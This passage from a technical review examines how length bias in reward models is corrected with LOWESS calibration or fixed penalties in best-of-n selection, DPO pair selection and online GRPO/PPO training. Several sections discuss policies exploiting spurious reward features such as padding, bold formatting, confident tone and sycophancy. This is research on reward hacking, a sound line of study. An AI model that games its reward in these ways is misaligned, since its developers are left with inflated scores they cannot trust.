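where each $\rho$ is the correlation between corrected score and length among the wrong or the right steps. A second term in the training objective keeps the corrected score predictive of correctness. Unlike LOWESS, this method uses labels to hold correctness fixed, so it need not treat a difference in length between right and wrong steps as bias.

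On its own, however, the second network raised average accuracy only from 57.9% to 58.2%. Adding a fixed penalty brought it to 60.1%, and retraining the reward model together with the network brought it to 61.5%. Most of the accuracy gain required more than correcting the scores with an estimated length bias. The full method also made the selected solutions 41% shorter on average.

### Fitting the trend within prompts

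Centring scores and lengths by prompt before fitting should prevent the most obvious failures in the best-of-64 test. On AlpacaEval, the pooled curve was too steep for the three Skywork models and reversed their preference for length. On GSM8K, it created a length preference where there was almost none. A curve fitted within prompts would be nearly flat for the four recent models on GSM8K, so it would leave their choices almost unchanged and probably avoid the 3.6-point loss for AllenAI-Llama-8B. It would also improve little on their uncorrected scores.

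Changing the calibration strength γ would be a poor substitute for subtracting the trend within prompts, because a developer would need to measure that trend anyway to find the right γ. If the correlation within prompts changes roughly linearly with γ, then on AlpacaEval it would reach zero at a γ of about 0.3 for the two Skywork-Qwen models, 0.7 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 1.4 for DeBERTa. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, γ would have to be negative.

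A correlation near zero within prompts doesn't guarantee better choices, as the results for DeBERTa on GSM8K and for AllenAI-Llama-8B with the probe show. The average correlation can also be zero when the reward model scores long answers higher on half of the prompts and short answers higher on the other half. A within-prompt fit corrects only the average trend, so it would leave both biases in place. It also wouldn't remove the advantage that long answers get from having more variable scores. Dividing the scores by their spread at each length, as one variant of bin means does, might remove it.

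Lamparth and colleagues define a prompt-centred version of the correction and recommend that researchers report results with it, but their best-of-64 test includes only the pooled LOWESS fit. The probe's better results don't show whether centring helps, because the probe, unlike LOWESS, both compares answers to the same prompt and changes the model's representation instead of using the measured length. Running LOWESS on the same answers with a separate constant for each prompt would distinguish the two effects. This test would need no new answers, since the 293 AlpacaEval prompts used for fitting already have 18,752, which give 18,459 independent comparisons within prompts.

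## Choosing training pairs for preference tuning

To build training pairs for DPO from a reward model's scores, a developer keeps the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of several answers to each prompt. This is best-of-n selection at both ends of the ranking, so a length bias affects both answers in each pair. Under the normal model used for best-of-n, with five samples, the preferred answer is on average $1.16\rho$ standard deviations longer than the typical answer and the rejected one $1.16\rho$ shorter, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and length within a prompt. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the preferred answer is on average 0.47 standard deviations longer than the rejected one, about twice the difference when the reward model ranks two random answers.

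### The pipeline

Huang and colleagues built their training pairs as follows.

1. **Collect answers.** Take about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, with five answers to each from the language model that is to be tuned. (Another group had already sampled and published these answers.)
2. **Score them.** Run the reward model on all 300,000 answers.
3. **Calibrate.** Fit one LOWESS curve to the 300,000 scores and lengths, and subtract it.
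4. **Select.** For each prompt, keep the answer with the highest calibrated score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected.
5. **Tune.** Run DPO on the resulting pairs, which takes two to three hours on eight H100 GPUs.

The correction can change both members of a pair. Suppose five answers have 900, 1,200, 1,500, 1,900 and 2,400 characters and score 1.0, 1.6, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.9. Under the uncorrected scores, the longest answer is preferred and the shortest is rejected. If the trend rises by 0.0006 per character, the corrected scores are 0.46, 0.88, 0.40, 0.36 and 0.46. The preferred answer now has 1,200 characters and the rejected one has 1,900.

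This setting suits the method because all the answers exist before anyone fits the trend. The calibration set is the set that needs correcting, so no length falls outside the fitted range. The curve also can't go out of date as the language model changes, because DPO doesn't use scores for new answers. Only the order of the scores matters, so a correction that changes their scale does no harm. Fitting one trend across all prompts is still a weakness, because each choice is among answers to a single prompt.

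### The 2024 results

Huang and colleagues tuned two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, with two reward models, FsfairX and GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg. Before tuning, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (the estimated win rates against GPT-4 Turbo at equal answer length) were 23.9% for Llama-3 and 47.0% for Gemma-2. The table gives the rates after tuning at six calibration strengths and, in brackets, the average answer length in characters.

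| γ | Llama-3, FsfairX | Llama-3, GRM | Gemma-2, FsfairX | Gemma-2, GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.8 (2,404) | 41.0 (2,438) | 62.8 (2,365) | 63.2 (2,106) |
| 0.2 | 42.6 (2,365) | 43.5 (2,375) | 64.0 (2,321) | 67.2 (2,117) |
| 0.4 | 46.4 (2,340) | 46.4 (2,303) | 62.7 (2,570) | 67.0 (1,939) |
| 0.6 | 48.1 (2,194) | 49.8 (2,194) | 67.6 (2,028) | 67.3 (1,860) |
| 0.8 | 50.3 (2,028) | 49.6 (1,986) | 68.9 (1,725) | 68.3 (1,638) |
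| 1.0 | 51.4 (1,867) | 50.5 (1,858) | 69.5 (1,798) | 70.5 (1,780) |

Full subtraction raised the rate by about 9.5 points for Llama-3 and 7 for Gemma-2, and shortened the answers by 15 to 24%. The largest γ tested gave the best result in every column, so the table doesn't show where overcorrection would begin to lower this measure.

Gemma-2's results don't change steadily as γ rises from 0 to 1. With GRM, the win rate rose by 4.0 points at γ = 0.2 although the answers became slightly longer. With FsfairX, γ = 0.4 gave the longest answers in the table. Gradually removing length bias shouldn't produce either result, so single runs probably vary by a few points for other reasons.

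The fixed penalty of 0.001 per character did nearly as well as LOWESS. It reached 48.4% with GRM on Llama-3 and 67.5% with FsfairX on Gemma-2, 2.1 points behind LOWESS in both cases. Two answers from one model usually differ less in length than answers from different models, so a badly chosen constant matters less for choosing training pairs than for ranking models.

Huang and colleagues also ran the tuned models on eight benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K and IFEval (following explicit instructions). DPO lowered the average score, and both corrections recovered part of the loss. In one of the Llama-3 combinations, the average was 62.7 before tuning, 60.9 after tuning on uncorrected scores, 62.1 with the penalty and 61.8 with LOWESS. In one of the Gemma-2 combinations, the corresponding averages were 63.7, 58.9, 60.5 and 60.8. The largest drop they mention, from 63.7 to 55.3,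 came from tuning Gemma-2 on uncorrected FsfairX scores. They suggest that Gemma-2 lost more because they trained it with a higher learning rate ($5 \times 10^{-7}$, against $3 \times 10^{-7}$ for Llama-3).

These averages are useful because they don't depend on a judge that might favour long answers. They support correcting for length, but not choosing LOWESS over a fixed penalty. The differences of 0.3 points between the two corrections are also too small to interpret without repeated runs. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, DPO on pairs chosen from Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own answers raised the model's MixEval-Hard score by 4.0 points at the best of 18 checkpoints but by 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. An average over eight benchmarks should vary less, but probably still too much to separate the two methods.

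### The 2026 repeat

Shinoda and colleagues used the same prompts, answers and language models in 2026. Their FsfairX is the same reward model, but their GRM is GRM-gemma2-2B, which is smaller than the 8-billion-parameter GRM of the 2024 runs. They also report plain win rates and MT-Bench scores, which Huang and colleagues don't give for their tuned models. The plain win rate is the AlpacaEval figure without adjustment for length. For MT-Bench, GPT-4o rated answers to 80 conversation questions from 1 to 10.

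| Language model | Reward model and correction | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | Not tuned | 26.1 | 32.1 | 1,968 | 7.34 |
| | GRM, uncorrected | 37.5 | 47.5 | 2,193 | 7.45 |
| | GRM, fixed penalty | 44.5 | 40.2 | 1,571 | 7.29 |
| | GRM, LOWESS | 39.8 | 47.6 | 2,119 | 7.58 |
| | FsfairX, uncorrected | 37.8 | 49.7 | 2,368 | 7.64 |
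| | FsfairX, fixed penalty | 44.0 | 46.9 | 1,881 | 7.60 |
| | FsfairX, LOWESS | 43.1 | 47.1 | 1,929 | 7.44 |
| Gemma-2 | Not tuned | 48.4 | 40.2 | 1,507 | 7.83 |
| | GRM, uncorrected | 58.8 | 57.2 | 1,779 | 8.01 |
| | GRM, fixed penalty | 61.5 | 50.0 | 1,400 | 7.84 |
| | GRM, LOWESS | 59.9 | 55.6 | 1,659 | 7.87 |
| | FsfairX, uncorrected | 55.3 | 58.6 | 1,931 | 8.07 |
| | FsfairX, fixed penalty | 61.0 | 54.6 | 1,611 | 8.16 |
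| | FsfairX, LOWESS | 60.6 | 51.3 | 1,522 | 7.96 |

LOWESS raised the length-controlled win rate in all four settings, by 5.3 points with FsfairX on either language model and by 1 to 2 points with GRM. The plain win rate fell in three of the four, with the largest drop, 7.2 points, for FsfairX on Gemma-2. MT-Bench scores also fell in three. Shinoda and colleagues think that the penalty and LOWESS both count too heavily against long answers.

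The MT-Bench losses are weak evidence. For FsfairX on Llama-3, Shinoda and colleagues also trained models on pairs chosen with their neuron method, once with all five of its features and once with each feature left out. The method edits under 0.1% of this reward model's neurons, yet MT-Bench ranged from 7.29 to 7.81 across these runs, and the length-controlled win rate ranged from 37.1% to 40.0%. LOWESS lowered MT-Bench by at most 0.2, well below the spread between these runs, and its gains in length-controlled win rate with GRM were also no larger than the spread. The changes with FsfairX on Gemma-2 are harder to attribute to chance, since the length-controlled rate rose by 5.3 points and the plain rate fell by 7.2.

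Settings that neither paper examines can matter as much as the correction. Both papers report results for Gemma-2 tuned on uncorrected FsfairX scores with the same learning rate. Huang and colleagues got a length-controlled win rate of 62.8% with answers of 2,365 characters, while Shinoda and colleagues got 55.3% with 1,931 characters. This 7.5-point difference is larger than the gain from LOWESS for this combination of models in either paper, which was about 7 points in 2024 and 5 in 2026. Batch size or sampling settings might explain the difference. Comparisons within one paper are therefore safer than comparisons across the two.

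Pairs chosen with the neuron method raised the length-controlled rate in all four settings, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, and the plain rate in three. With GRM on Gemma-2, the plain rate fell by 0.6 points and the MT-Bench score by 0.12, so Shinoda and colleagues slightly overstate the results when they describe them as improvement without a trade-off.

### What the correction did to the pairs

Shinoda and colleagues also counted how often the preferred answer was the longer one of its pair:

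| Correction | GRM | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 63.2% |
| Fixed penalty | 25.7% | 41.1% |
| LOWESS | 52.7% | 41.7% |
| Neuron method | 51.7% | 63.4% |

For FsfairX, LOWESS turned a preference for the longer answer into a preference for the shorter one. The pooled fit produced the same reversal for the three Skywork models in the best-of-64 test. Under the normal model, the shares of 63.2% and 41.7% correspond to within-prompt correlations of about +0.20 and −0.13. If the share changes linearly with γ, it would reach 50% at about γ = 0.6, close to the 0.65 at which FsfairX would have treated plain and elaborate answers alike on RM-Bench.

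GRM had little length bias to correct, and LOWESS changed little, but the fixed penalty of 0.001 per character made the shorter answer win in three pairs out of four. GRM's scores in these runs probably span a narrow range, which would make that penalty large by comparison.

Preferring the longer answer in half of the pairs may not be enough to stop answers from growing. Shinoda and colleagues also chose pairs with INF-ORM, the 70-billion-parameter reward model, which preferred the longer answer in 50.8% of them. Answers still grew during tuning, from 1,968 to 2,201 characters for Llama-3 and from 1,507 to 1,919 for Gemma-2. This is possibly because the share doesn't reflect how much longer the preferred answers are, or because the tuned models learned other features that add length, since the answers INF-ORM preferred had more bold text in 67% of pairs. With FsfairX and LOWESS, where the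 shorter answer was preferred in 58% of pairs, answers from both language models ended within 40 characters of their original length. A developer who wants to keep answers the same length may therefore need pairs in which the shorter answer is preferred more often.

Correcting for length also affected formatting. On the MT-Bench questions, Gemma-2's answers averaged 14.8 bold markers before tuning, 18.6 after tuning on uncorrected FsfairX scores and 14.2 with LOWESS. With GRM, answers averaged 0.50 exclamation marks without correction, 0.62 with LOWESS and 0.66 with the penalty. This is a small example of a policy picking up one surface feature as the reward for another falls, though a difference of about one exclamation mark in eight answers may be chance.

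### Which win rate to believe

Tuning on corrected pairs improved the answers, according to the judge, without making them longer. Both win rates rose from their levels before tuning, although they move in opposite directions in other comparisons. With FsfairX and LOWESS, Gemma-2's plain rate rose from 40.2% to 51.3% and its length-controlled rate from 48.4% to 60.6%, while its answers averaged 1,522 characters, almost the same as before tuning. Llama-3's plain rate rose by 15 points and its length-controlled rate by 17, while its answers became 39 characters shorter.

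Training on uncorrected pairs produced answers about 400 characters longer and raised the judge's plain preference by another 7.2 points for Gemma-2 and 2.7 for Llama-3. The dispute is whether the extra text was useful, in which case the correction threw away real quality, or padding that the judge was wrong to reward.

Some evidence suggests that length inflates the plain win rate after DPO. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, compared each answer with a reference answer from the same length interval, whereas AlpacaEval uses one fixed reference whatever the length. They tested the TÜLU 2 language models at three sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, before and after DPO. DPO still raised win rates against references of similar length, but by less than on ordinary AlpacaEval.

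The same paper also gives a reason not to dismiss the judge's preference for long answers entirely, since GPT-4 seems to prefer them partly because they usually contain more information. When Hu and colleagues pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, the result lost to the single copy more often than it won. Answers written to a request for detail, which contained more information by their entropy measure, won more often than ordinary ones. The experiment doesn't show how much information a user wanted.

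The length-controlled win rate comes from a regression much like the one used to select the training pairs, so good results on it partly reflect that similarity. It also can't show whether the selection overcorrected for length.

Length also still partly influences the length-controlled rate. Lamparth and colleagues cite a range of 23% to 29% from *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a paper from Meta and New York University. It describes a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO to obey word limits in the prompt. The experiment based the limit for each AlpacaEval instruction on the shortest answer from three strong models, then scaled these limits to produce answers of different lengths. The model's length-controlled rate moved by six points even though its weights stayed the same.

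All of the 2026 gains from LOWESS are smaller than six points, and the 2024 gains are only somewhat larger. The comparison is a little unfair to the correction, since limits scaled down as far as a tenth change length much more than tuning on calibrated pairs does. Still, a gain of two or three points that comes with a change in length is weak evidence about quality.

The two rates also diverged in that paper under a different kind of training. Ordinary DPO gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a plain rate of 25.8% and a length-controlled rate of 26.3%. DPO with word limits in the training data gave 22.7% and 26.5%, and the average answer to prompts without a limit shrank from 308 words to 285. So whenever answers get shorter, one might expect the plain rate to fall while the length-controlled rate stays the same or rises, and this pattern doesn't by itself show whether the answers got better.

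The 2026 runs with GRM and the fixed penalty are the clearest warning against relying on the length-controlled rate. For both language models, this combination had the highest length-controlled rate of any run in the table, but the lowest plain rate and MT-Bench score of any tuned model. The tuned Llama-3 gave answers 20% shorter than before tuning and scored slightly below the untuned model on MT-Bench. A developer choosing by the length-controlled rate alone would have picked the reward signal that scored the shorter answer higher in three pairs out of four. The fixed penalty also beat LOWESS on the length-controlled rate in all four settings, the reverse of the 2024 result.

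Neither rate is enough to judge success by itself, so papers should report both, along with answer length. An improvement in the length-controlled rate with no loss in the plain rate would be more convincing than a gain in either alone. LOWESS achieved this in one of the four 2026 settings, GRM on Llama-3. The gains there were 2.2 and 0.1 points, which may be noise. Comparing models tuned to give answers of about the same length, or matching references by length as Hu and colleagues do, avoids much of the problem.

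*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes putting the desired length in the prompt. It argues that a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff has no correct length unless we know whether the reader wants a few sentences or several pages. In its version of AlpacaEval, an answer that exceeds the stated limit loses automatically, and the judge compares the others as usual. An answer well below the limit gets no fixed penalty, but useful detail can still count in the comparison. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Shinoda and colleagues tested their tuned models this way.

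### Human judgments

Neither paper reports a human evaluation of the tuned models. Shinoda and colleagues list their reliance on language model judges as a limitation, since these judges may share the reward models' biases. They also ran TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, but only for the uncorrected scores and their neuron method. For LOWESS, the eight benchmarks of 2024 are therefore the only evidence on tuned models that doesn't depend mainly on a language model's preferences.

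Votes on the tuned models would help, and LMArena has shown that collecting them for DPO-tuned models is practical. But ordinary votes would not settle the dispute, because voters also favour long answers. The two Gemma-2 models tuned with FsfairX would be a good test, as the win rates conflict most for these two. Annotators could compare them on ordinary prompts and on prompts that state the desired answer length. If the model trained on uncorrected pairs won only on the ordinary prompts, its extra 400 characters would look like padding.

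## The calibrated score as a reward in online reinforcement learning

DPO uses the calibrated score only once, to choose pairs from existing answers. In online reinforcement learning, the policy keeps generating new answers, so a length trend fitted before training has to correct the scores of answers that may be quite different from those in the calibration set.

No published PPO or GRPO run appears to use the residual of a fitted length trend as its reward. Huang and colleagues tuned language models with DPO, Zhao and colleagues reported DPO and best-of-n results for their curved correction, and Lamparth and colleagues tested LOWESS only in best-of-64 selection. Current knowledge of this use comes from theory and from online runs with other corrections.

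### Answers outside the fitted range

Answer lengths can change a lot during training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard GRPO increased Qwen3-8B's average answer length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a benchmark of difficult user prompts. A calibration set sampled from the starting model would contain few answers that long.

The developer then has to decide what to subtract at lengths where the curve has no data. In the earlier worked example, the trend reaches 1.2 at 2,000 characters and is still rising by 0.1 per 500. For an answer of 4,000 characters, holding the curve flat subtracts 1.2 points, and extending the last segment subtracts 1.6. If the bias does keep rising at that rate, the flat curve leaves a bonus of 0.4 points. This bonus multiplies the answer's odds by about 55 when $\beta = 0.1$, according to the closed form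 for the optimal policy.

A worse choice is to stop correcting where data are sparse, as the local average does. In online training, an answer just beyond the range would keep its whole length bonus, about 1.2 points in the example, while a slightly shorter one would lose it. The policy could then raise its reward by writing answers long enough to fall outside the range.

Prompting the starting model for longer answers and scoring those too would extend the range of lengths with little extra compute. The range should go beyond the expected final length, because answers can grow during training and then shrink. This happened in the same paper with a method that rescales rewards relative to the group, which kept Qwen3-8B's average at 1,178 tokens while its benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

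Even inside the range, a curve can be wrong for the policy's new answers. Lamparth and colleagues give an example in which the score contains $L + L^2$, where $L$ is standardized length. This bonus falls as length increases to $L = -0.5$, then rises. A straight-line correction fitted to answers with an average $L$ of 0 has a slope of 1.0, but one fitted to answers with an average of −1.5 has a slope of −1.4, so subtracting it rewards longer answers. With the same starting policy and reward model, the first correction lowers true reward by 0.10 and the second raises it by 0.14, because longer answers from this policy tend to be better. LOWESS would follow the curve wherever it had data, but a LOWESS curve fitted only to short answers would also slope the wrong way at its upper end.

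### Refitting during training

Refitting the curve on each batch keeps it up to date but makes the reward depend on the policy. With calibration at full strength, an accurate refit makes the average calibrated score zero at every length, regardless of the answers' quality.

This removes any incentive to choose a better length. Since an answer determines its own length $\ell$, the policy's log-probability splits into two parts:

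$$\log \pi(y \mid q) = \log \pi(\ell \mid q) + \log \pi(y \mid \ell, q).$$

If the average calibrated score is zero at each length on a prompt, the expected update through the length part is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{cal}}\,\nabla \log \pi(\ell \mid q)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{cal}} \mid \ell, q]\,\nabla \log \pi(\ell \mid q)\big] = 0.$$

The reward can still favour better answers of a given length, but it doesn't favour long answers over short ones, even when the long ones are more useful. If the regression is fitted to all prompts together, the calibrated score averages zero only across the whole set, so the reward on individual prompts can still push the policy towards longer or shorter answers.

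Suppose training improves the true reward of long answers by 0.4 points and of short ones by 0.1. A frozen curve leaves both gains in the reward, but a refitted curve rises by the same amounts and cancels them, so the policy isn't rewarded for the larger improvement in its long answers. But if the policy has only found new padding that raises the reward model's scores, the refitted curve removes that false gain too. Scores and lengths alone can't separate these two cases, for the same reason that they can't determine the calibration strength.

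Refitting the curve on each batch also keeps the average reward near zero, so a developer can't use it to follow progress. The curve is noisier too, because a batch is smaller than a typical calibration set. LOWESS gives an isolated answer a residual near zero, so the first answers to reach a new length get a reward near zero whatever their original score. Fitting on the last several batches would reduce the noise and this effect, but the curve would lag behind changes in the policy.

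The closest published procedure is that of Zhao and colleagues, who alternate between fitting the length curve and training the reward model. They do this before any policy training, on fixed preference data, and their objective keeps the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which ties the scores to human labels. A curve refitted during reinforcement learning has no such labels to constrain it.

### The spread of scores and the KL penalty

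Subtracting a trend also changes the scale of the reward. The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so multiplying every score by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. Subtracting a least-squares line leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of the original standard deviation, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and length. The standard deviation shrinks by 4% at a correlation of 0.29, the average magnitude that Huang and colleagues found on RewardBench, and by 20% at 0.6.

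Lamparth and colleagues separate this effect from the removal of length by rescaling the corrected score to the spread of the original score. If the rescaling factor is $\alpha$, training on the unscaled corrected score with penalty $\beta$ gives the same optimum as training on the rescaled one with penalty $\alpha\beta$. When $\rho = 0.6$, $\alpha$ is 1.25, so a penalty of 0.1 on the unscaled score is equivalent to 0.125 on the rescaled one.

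The correction subtracts the same amount from two answers of equal length, so the gap between their scores and their relative odds at a given $\beta$ don't change. Overall, though, the policy moves less from the starting model. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the KL divergence at the optimum is $s^2/2\beta^2$. For $s = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ that is 2.0, and after a correction with $\rho = 0.6$ it is 1.28. Comparing policies at equal $\beta$ therefore partly compares more training with less, and the policy that moved less may look better or worse for that reason alone.

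The spread can also grow. In the earlier example with prompts P and Q, the two answers to each prompt had equal scores until the pooled correction put them 0.47 points apart. Removing only the length term from a joint regression can increase the overall spread too, if length is negatively correlated with the other features that raise the score. Lamparth and colleagues give an example where the mean squared score rises from 1.25 to 2.0.

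GRPO changes the scale again. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and normalizes their rewards within the group, with a formula that *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) states as

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

If we treat the mean and the standard deviation $s_q$ as fixed for a prompt, the mean disappears into the normalizing constant and the optimum becomes

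$$\pi^*(y \mid q) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)\, e^{r(q,y)/(\beta s_q)}.$$

The effective penalty is $\beta s_q$, so when subtraction shrinks the spread $s_q$ within a group, it lowers the penalty by the same factor and the two scale effects cancel. The gaps between equally long answers then count for more. PPO code that divides rewards by their standard deviation over a batch does something similar, but with one factor for all prompts.

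The cancellation is sometimes undesirable. In the group below, the score rises by 0.001 points per character, and this trend explains nearly all of the differences in score.

| Length | Score | Normalized score | Calibrated score | Normalized calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.00 | −1.37 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 800 | 1.45 | −0.34 | 0.65 | 1.41 |
| 1,200 | 1.75 | 0.34 | 0.55 | −1.41 |
| 1,600 | 2.20 | 1.37 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

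After calibration, the scores differ by at most 0.1 points, which could easily be noise. Normalization stretches this range to 2.8 units, slightly wider than the normalized range of the original scores, which spanned 1.2 points. Normalization would also amplify an error in the fitted slope, and on a prompt where all the answers are about equally good, that error could decide the ranking. Dividing by the standard deviation of the uncorrected scores would avoid this problem.

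GRPO makes calibration easier because it already samples several answers to every prompt. A developer can use these to fit the trend between reward score and length within prompts, without sampling more.

### What a fixed dataset cannot show

The theorem by Lamparth and colleagues shows that developers can't tell whether the correction will work by checking the corrected score on a dataset before paying for training, even if they know the true rewards. The theorem's four cases differ only in the starting policy, so every statistic computed from the dataset is identical in all of them. Yet the correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds but increases another bias in the second, replaces one bias with another without raising true reward in the third, and lowers true reward in the fourth.

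A reward only reweights what the starting policy already tends to write. If the policy's long answers are also its careful ones, removing a bonus for length makes careful answers less likely. A dataset written by other models doesn't show whether length and care go together in this policy's answers.

The theorem doesn't rule out a check on answers from the starting policy itself. If their true rewards $r^*$ were known, the expected true reward after training on one prompt would be

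$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r^* e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

This is practical only for mild training, because the number of samples needed grows roughly as $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is about 7 for a divergence of 2 and 22,000 for a divergence of 10. When the divergence is large, the developer has to train the policy and examine its answers.

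Lamparth and colleagues also prove that we can distinguish the four outcomes by comparing the policies tuned on the original and corrected scores, in both true reward and the other spurious features. This follows almost directly from their definitions, and the comparison requires knowing the true reward and listing the spurious features in advance. Their impossibility result is more informative, although it shows only that the four outcomes can look alike, not how often each occurs. They cite some evidence that the problem is real, a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy.

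### A Gaussian example

A small example shows how the starting policy decides the outcome. Describe each answer by its length $y_1$, a second spurious feature $y_2$ such as a confident tone, and its true reward $y_3$. The reward model simply adds them:

$$r = y_1 + y_2 + y_3.$$

The starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For any linear reward $c^\top y$, multiplying this density by $e^{c^\top y/\beta}$ and completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same covariance and the mean

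$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[y] = \frac{\Sigma c}{\beta}.$$

The original score has $c = (1,1,1)$. A correction that removes exactly the length term has $c = (0,1,1)$. The difference between the two policies' means is

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,(\Sigma_{11},\ \Sigma_{12},\ \Sigma_{13}).$$

Average length falls by $\Sigma_{11}/\beta$, as intended. The second feature, tone, changes by $-\Sigma_{12}/\beta$, and true reward changes by $-\Sigma_{13}/\beta$. Their signs depend only on how length covaries with tone and true reward in the starting policy's answers. In the table, $\beta$ and all variances are 1, and tone and true reward are uncorrelated.

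| $\Sigma_{12}$ | $\Sigma_{13}$ | Change in second feature | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.4 | Success, with more of another bias |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | +0.5 | −0.4 | One bias replaces another |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | Overcorrection |

In this example, length adds nothing to true reward, and the correction removes exactly the undeserved bonus for length. The correction can still lower true reward, because the bonus happened to move the policy towards better answers. Satisfying the independence assumption on the calibration set therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy. A weaker correction wouldn't avoid this problem, since both changes are proportional to the calibration strength.

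"Lower" here means lower than the uncorrected policy would have reached. The corrected policy's average true reward rises from zero before training to 1.0 in all four rows, whereas the uncorrected policy would have reached 0.6 in the first two rows and 1.4 in the last two.

Much of the loss in the last row also comes from scale. The KL divergence is $c^\top \Sigma c/2\beta^2$, or 1.9 for the uncorrected policy and 1.0 for the corrected one. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.73 gives the corrected policy the same KL divergence as the uncorrected one and raises its true reward to 1.38, close to the uncorrected policy's 1.4. In the third row, the same adjustment brings the corrected policy's true reward only to 1.18, so most of that loss remains.

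Some of these correlations exist in real answers. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight language models to people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the person were 124.5 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. If sycophantic answers are shorter, $\Sigma_{12}$ is negative for sycophancy, and removing a reward for length should make a policy more sycophantic.

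### A GRPO run with a fixed penalty

The nearest experiment to online training on a calibrated score is a GRPO run by Lamparth and colleagues. It used a fixed length penalty and no fitted trend. They tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts for 600 steps, with $\beta = 0.02$ and a Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B. The reward was

$$r(q,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100},$$

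with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four random seeds for each value.

| Measure | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

TriviaQA asks factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, where the model chooses among given options, didn't change. An AUROC of 0.65 means a random correct answer gets a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one 65% of the time. Tuning without the penalty left TriviaQA accuracy and both confidence measures unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, since qualifications make answers longer and reward models already tend to give higher scores to confident answers.

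Sycophancy did not change significantly, despite the correlation found in the Reddit replies. So a correlation between two features is not enough to predict which one a policy will exploit.

The result is a clear warning about penalizing length, but the penalty was probably far stronger than a fitted trend would be. Huang and colleagues' constant amounts to about 0.43 points per 100 tokens, compared with 4 or 8 here, though the comparison is rough because the scores are on different scales. A better guide is the correlation of 0.134 between score and length within AlpacaEval prompts for Skywork-Llama-8B, apparently the same reward model. With that correlation, if lengths within a prompt have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, a trend of 8 points per 100 tokens would require scores with a standard deviation of about 60 points. By comparison, the average gap between better and worse answers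 on RewardBench 2 was only 10.7 points for the related Skywork-Qwen-8B.

The run also provides little evidence about the optimum in the theorem. At that optimum, with $\beta = 0.02$ and no normalization, a penalty of 8 would cut an answer's odds by a factor of $e^{40}$ for every ten extra tokens. The average answer shrank by only 34 tokens, so training probably stopped well short of the optimum.

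### Other online comparisons

Li and colleagues ran PPO with a much weaker penalty, 0.001 per unit of length, to compare with their own debiased reward model. They tuned two Llama models on 20,000 prompts and measured average accuracy on nine benchmarks. With the penalty, accuracy fell from the baseline's 62.83% to 61.36% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and rose from 55.68% to 56.54% for a version of Llama 3 with supervised tuning only. With their retrained reward model, the two models reached 66.20% and 59.25%. They mention post-hoc calibration as related work but did not test a fitted residual.

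Large changes on individual benchmarks partly cancel out in the averages. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalty lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 8 points and on MMLU by 7, but raised it on the reading test RACE by 12 and on TriviaQA by 15. The baseline's TriviaQA score was only 32.6%, and tuning on an uncorrected Skywork reward model raised it to 49.0%, so the gain may reflect a better answer format more than the penalty. For the other Llama model, the penalty left TriviaQA almost unchanged. Length penalties therefore don't seem to generally cause the steep loss seen in the GRPO run.

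Length penalties in GRPO for reasoning tasks also tend to make accuracy collapse early in training as answers get shorter, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). One remedy, GRPO-λ, penalizes length only on the prompts that the policy already answers correctly most often. The reward in these tasks comes from checking the final answer, so there is no length bias to remove and the penalty discourages useful reasoning. Subtracting a fitted trend, unlike applying a constant penalty, would not penalize length where the trend is flat, but it could do similar harm if long answers scored higher because their reasoning was better.

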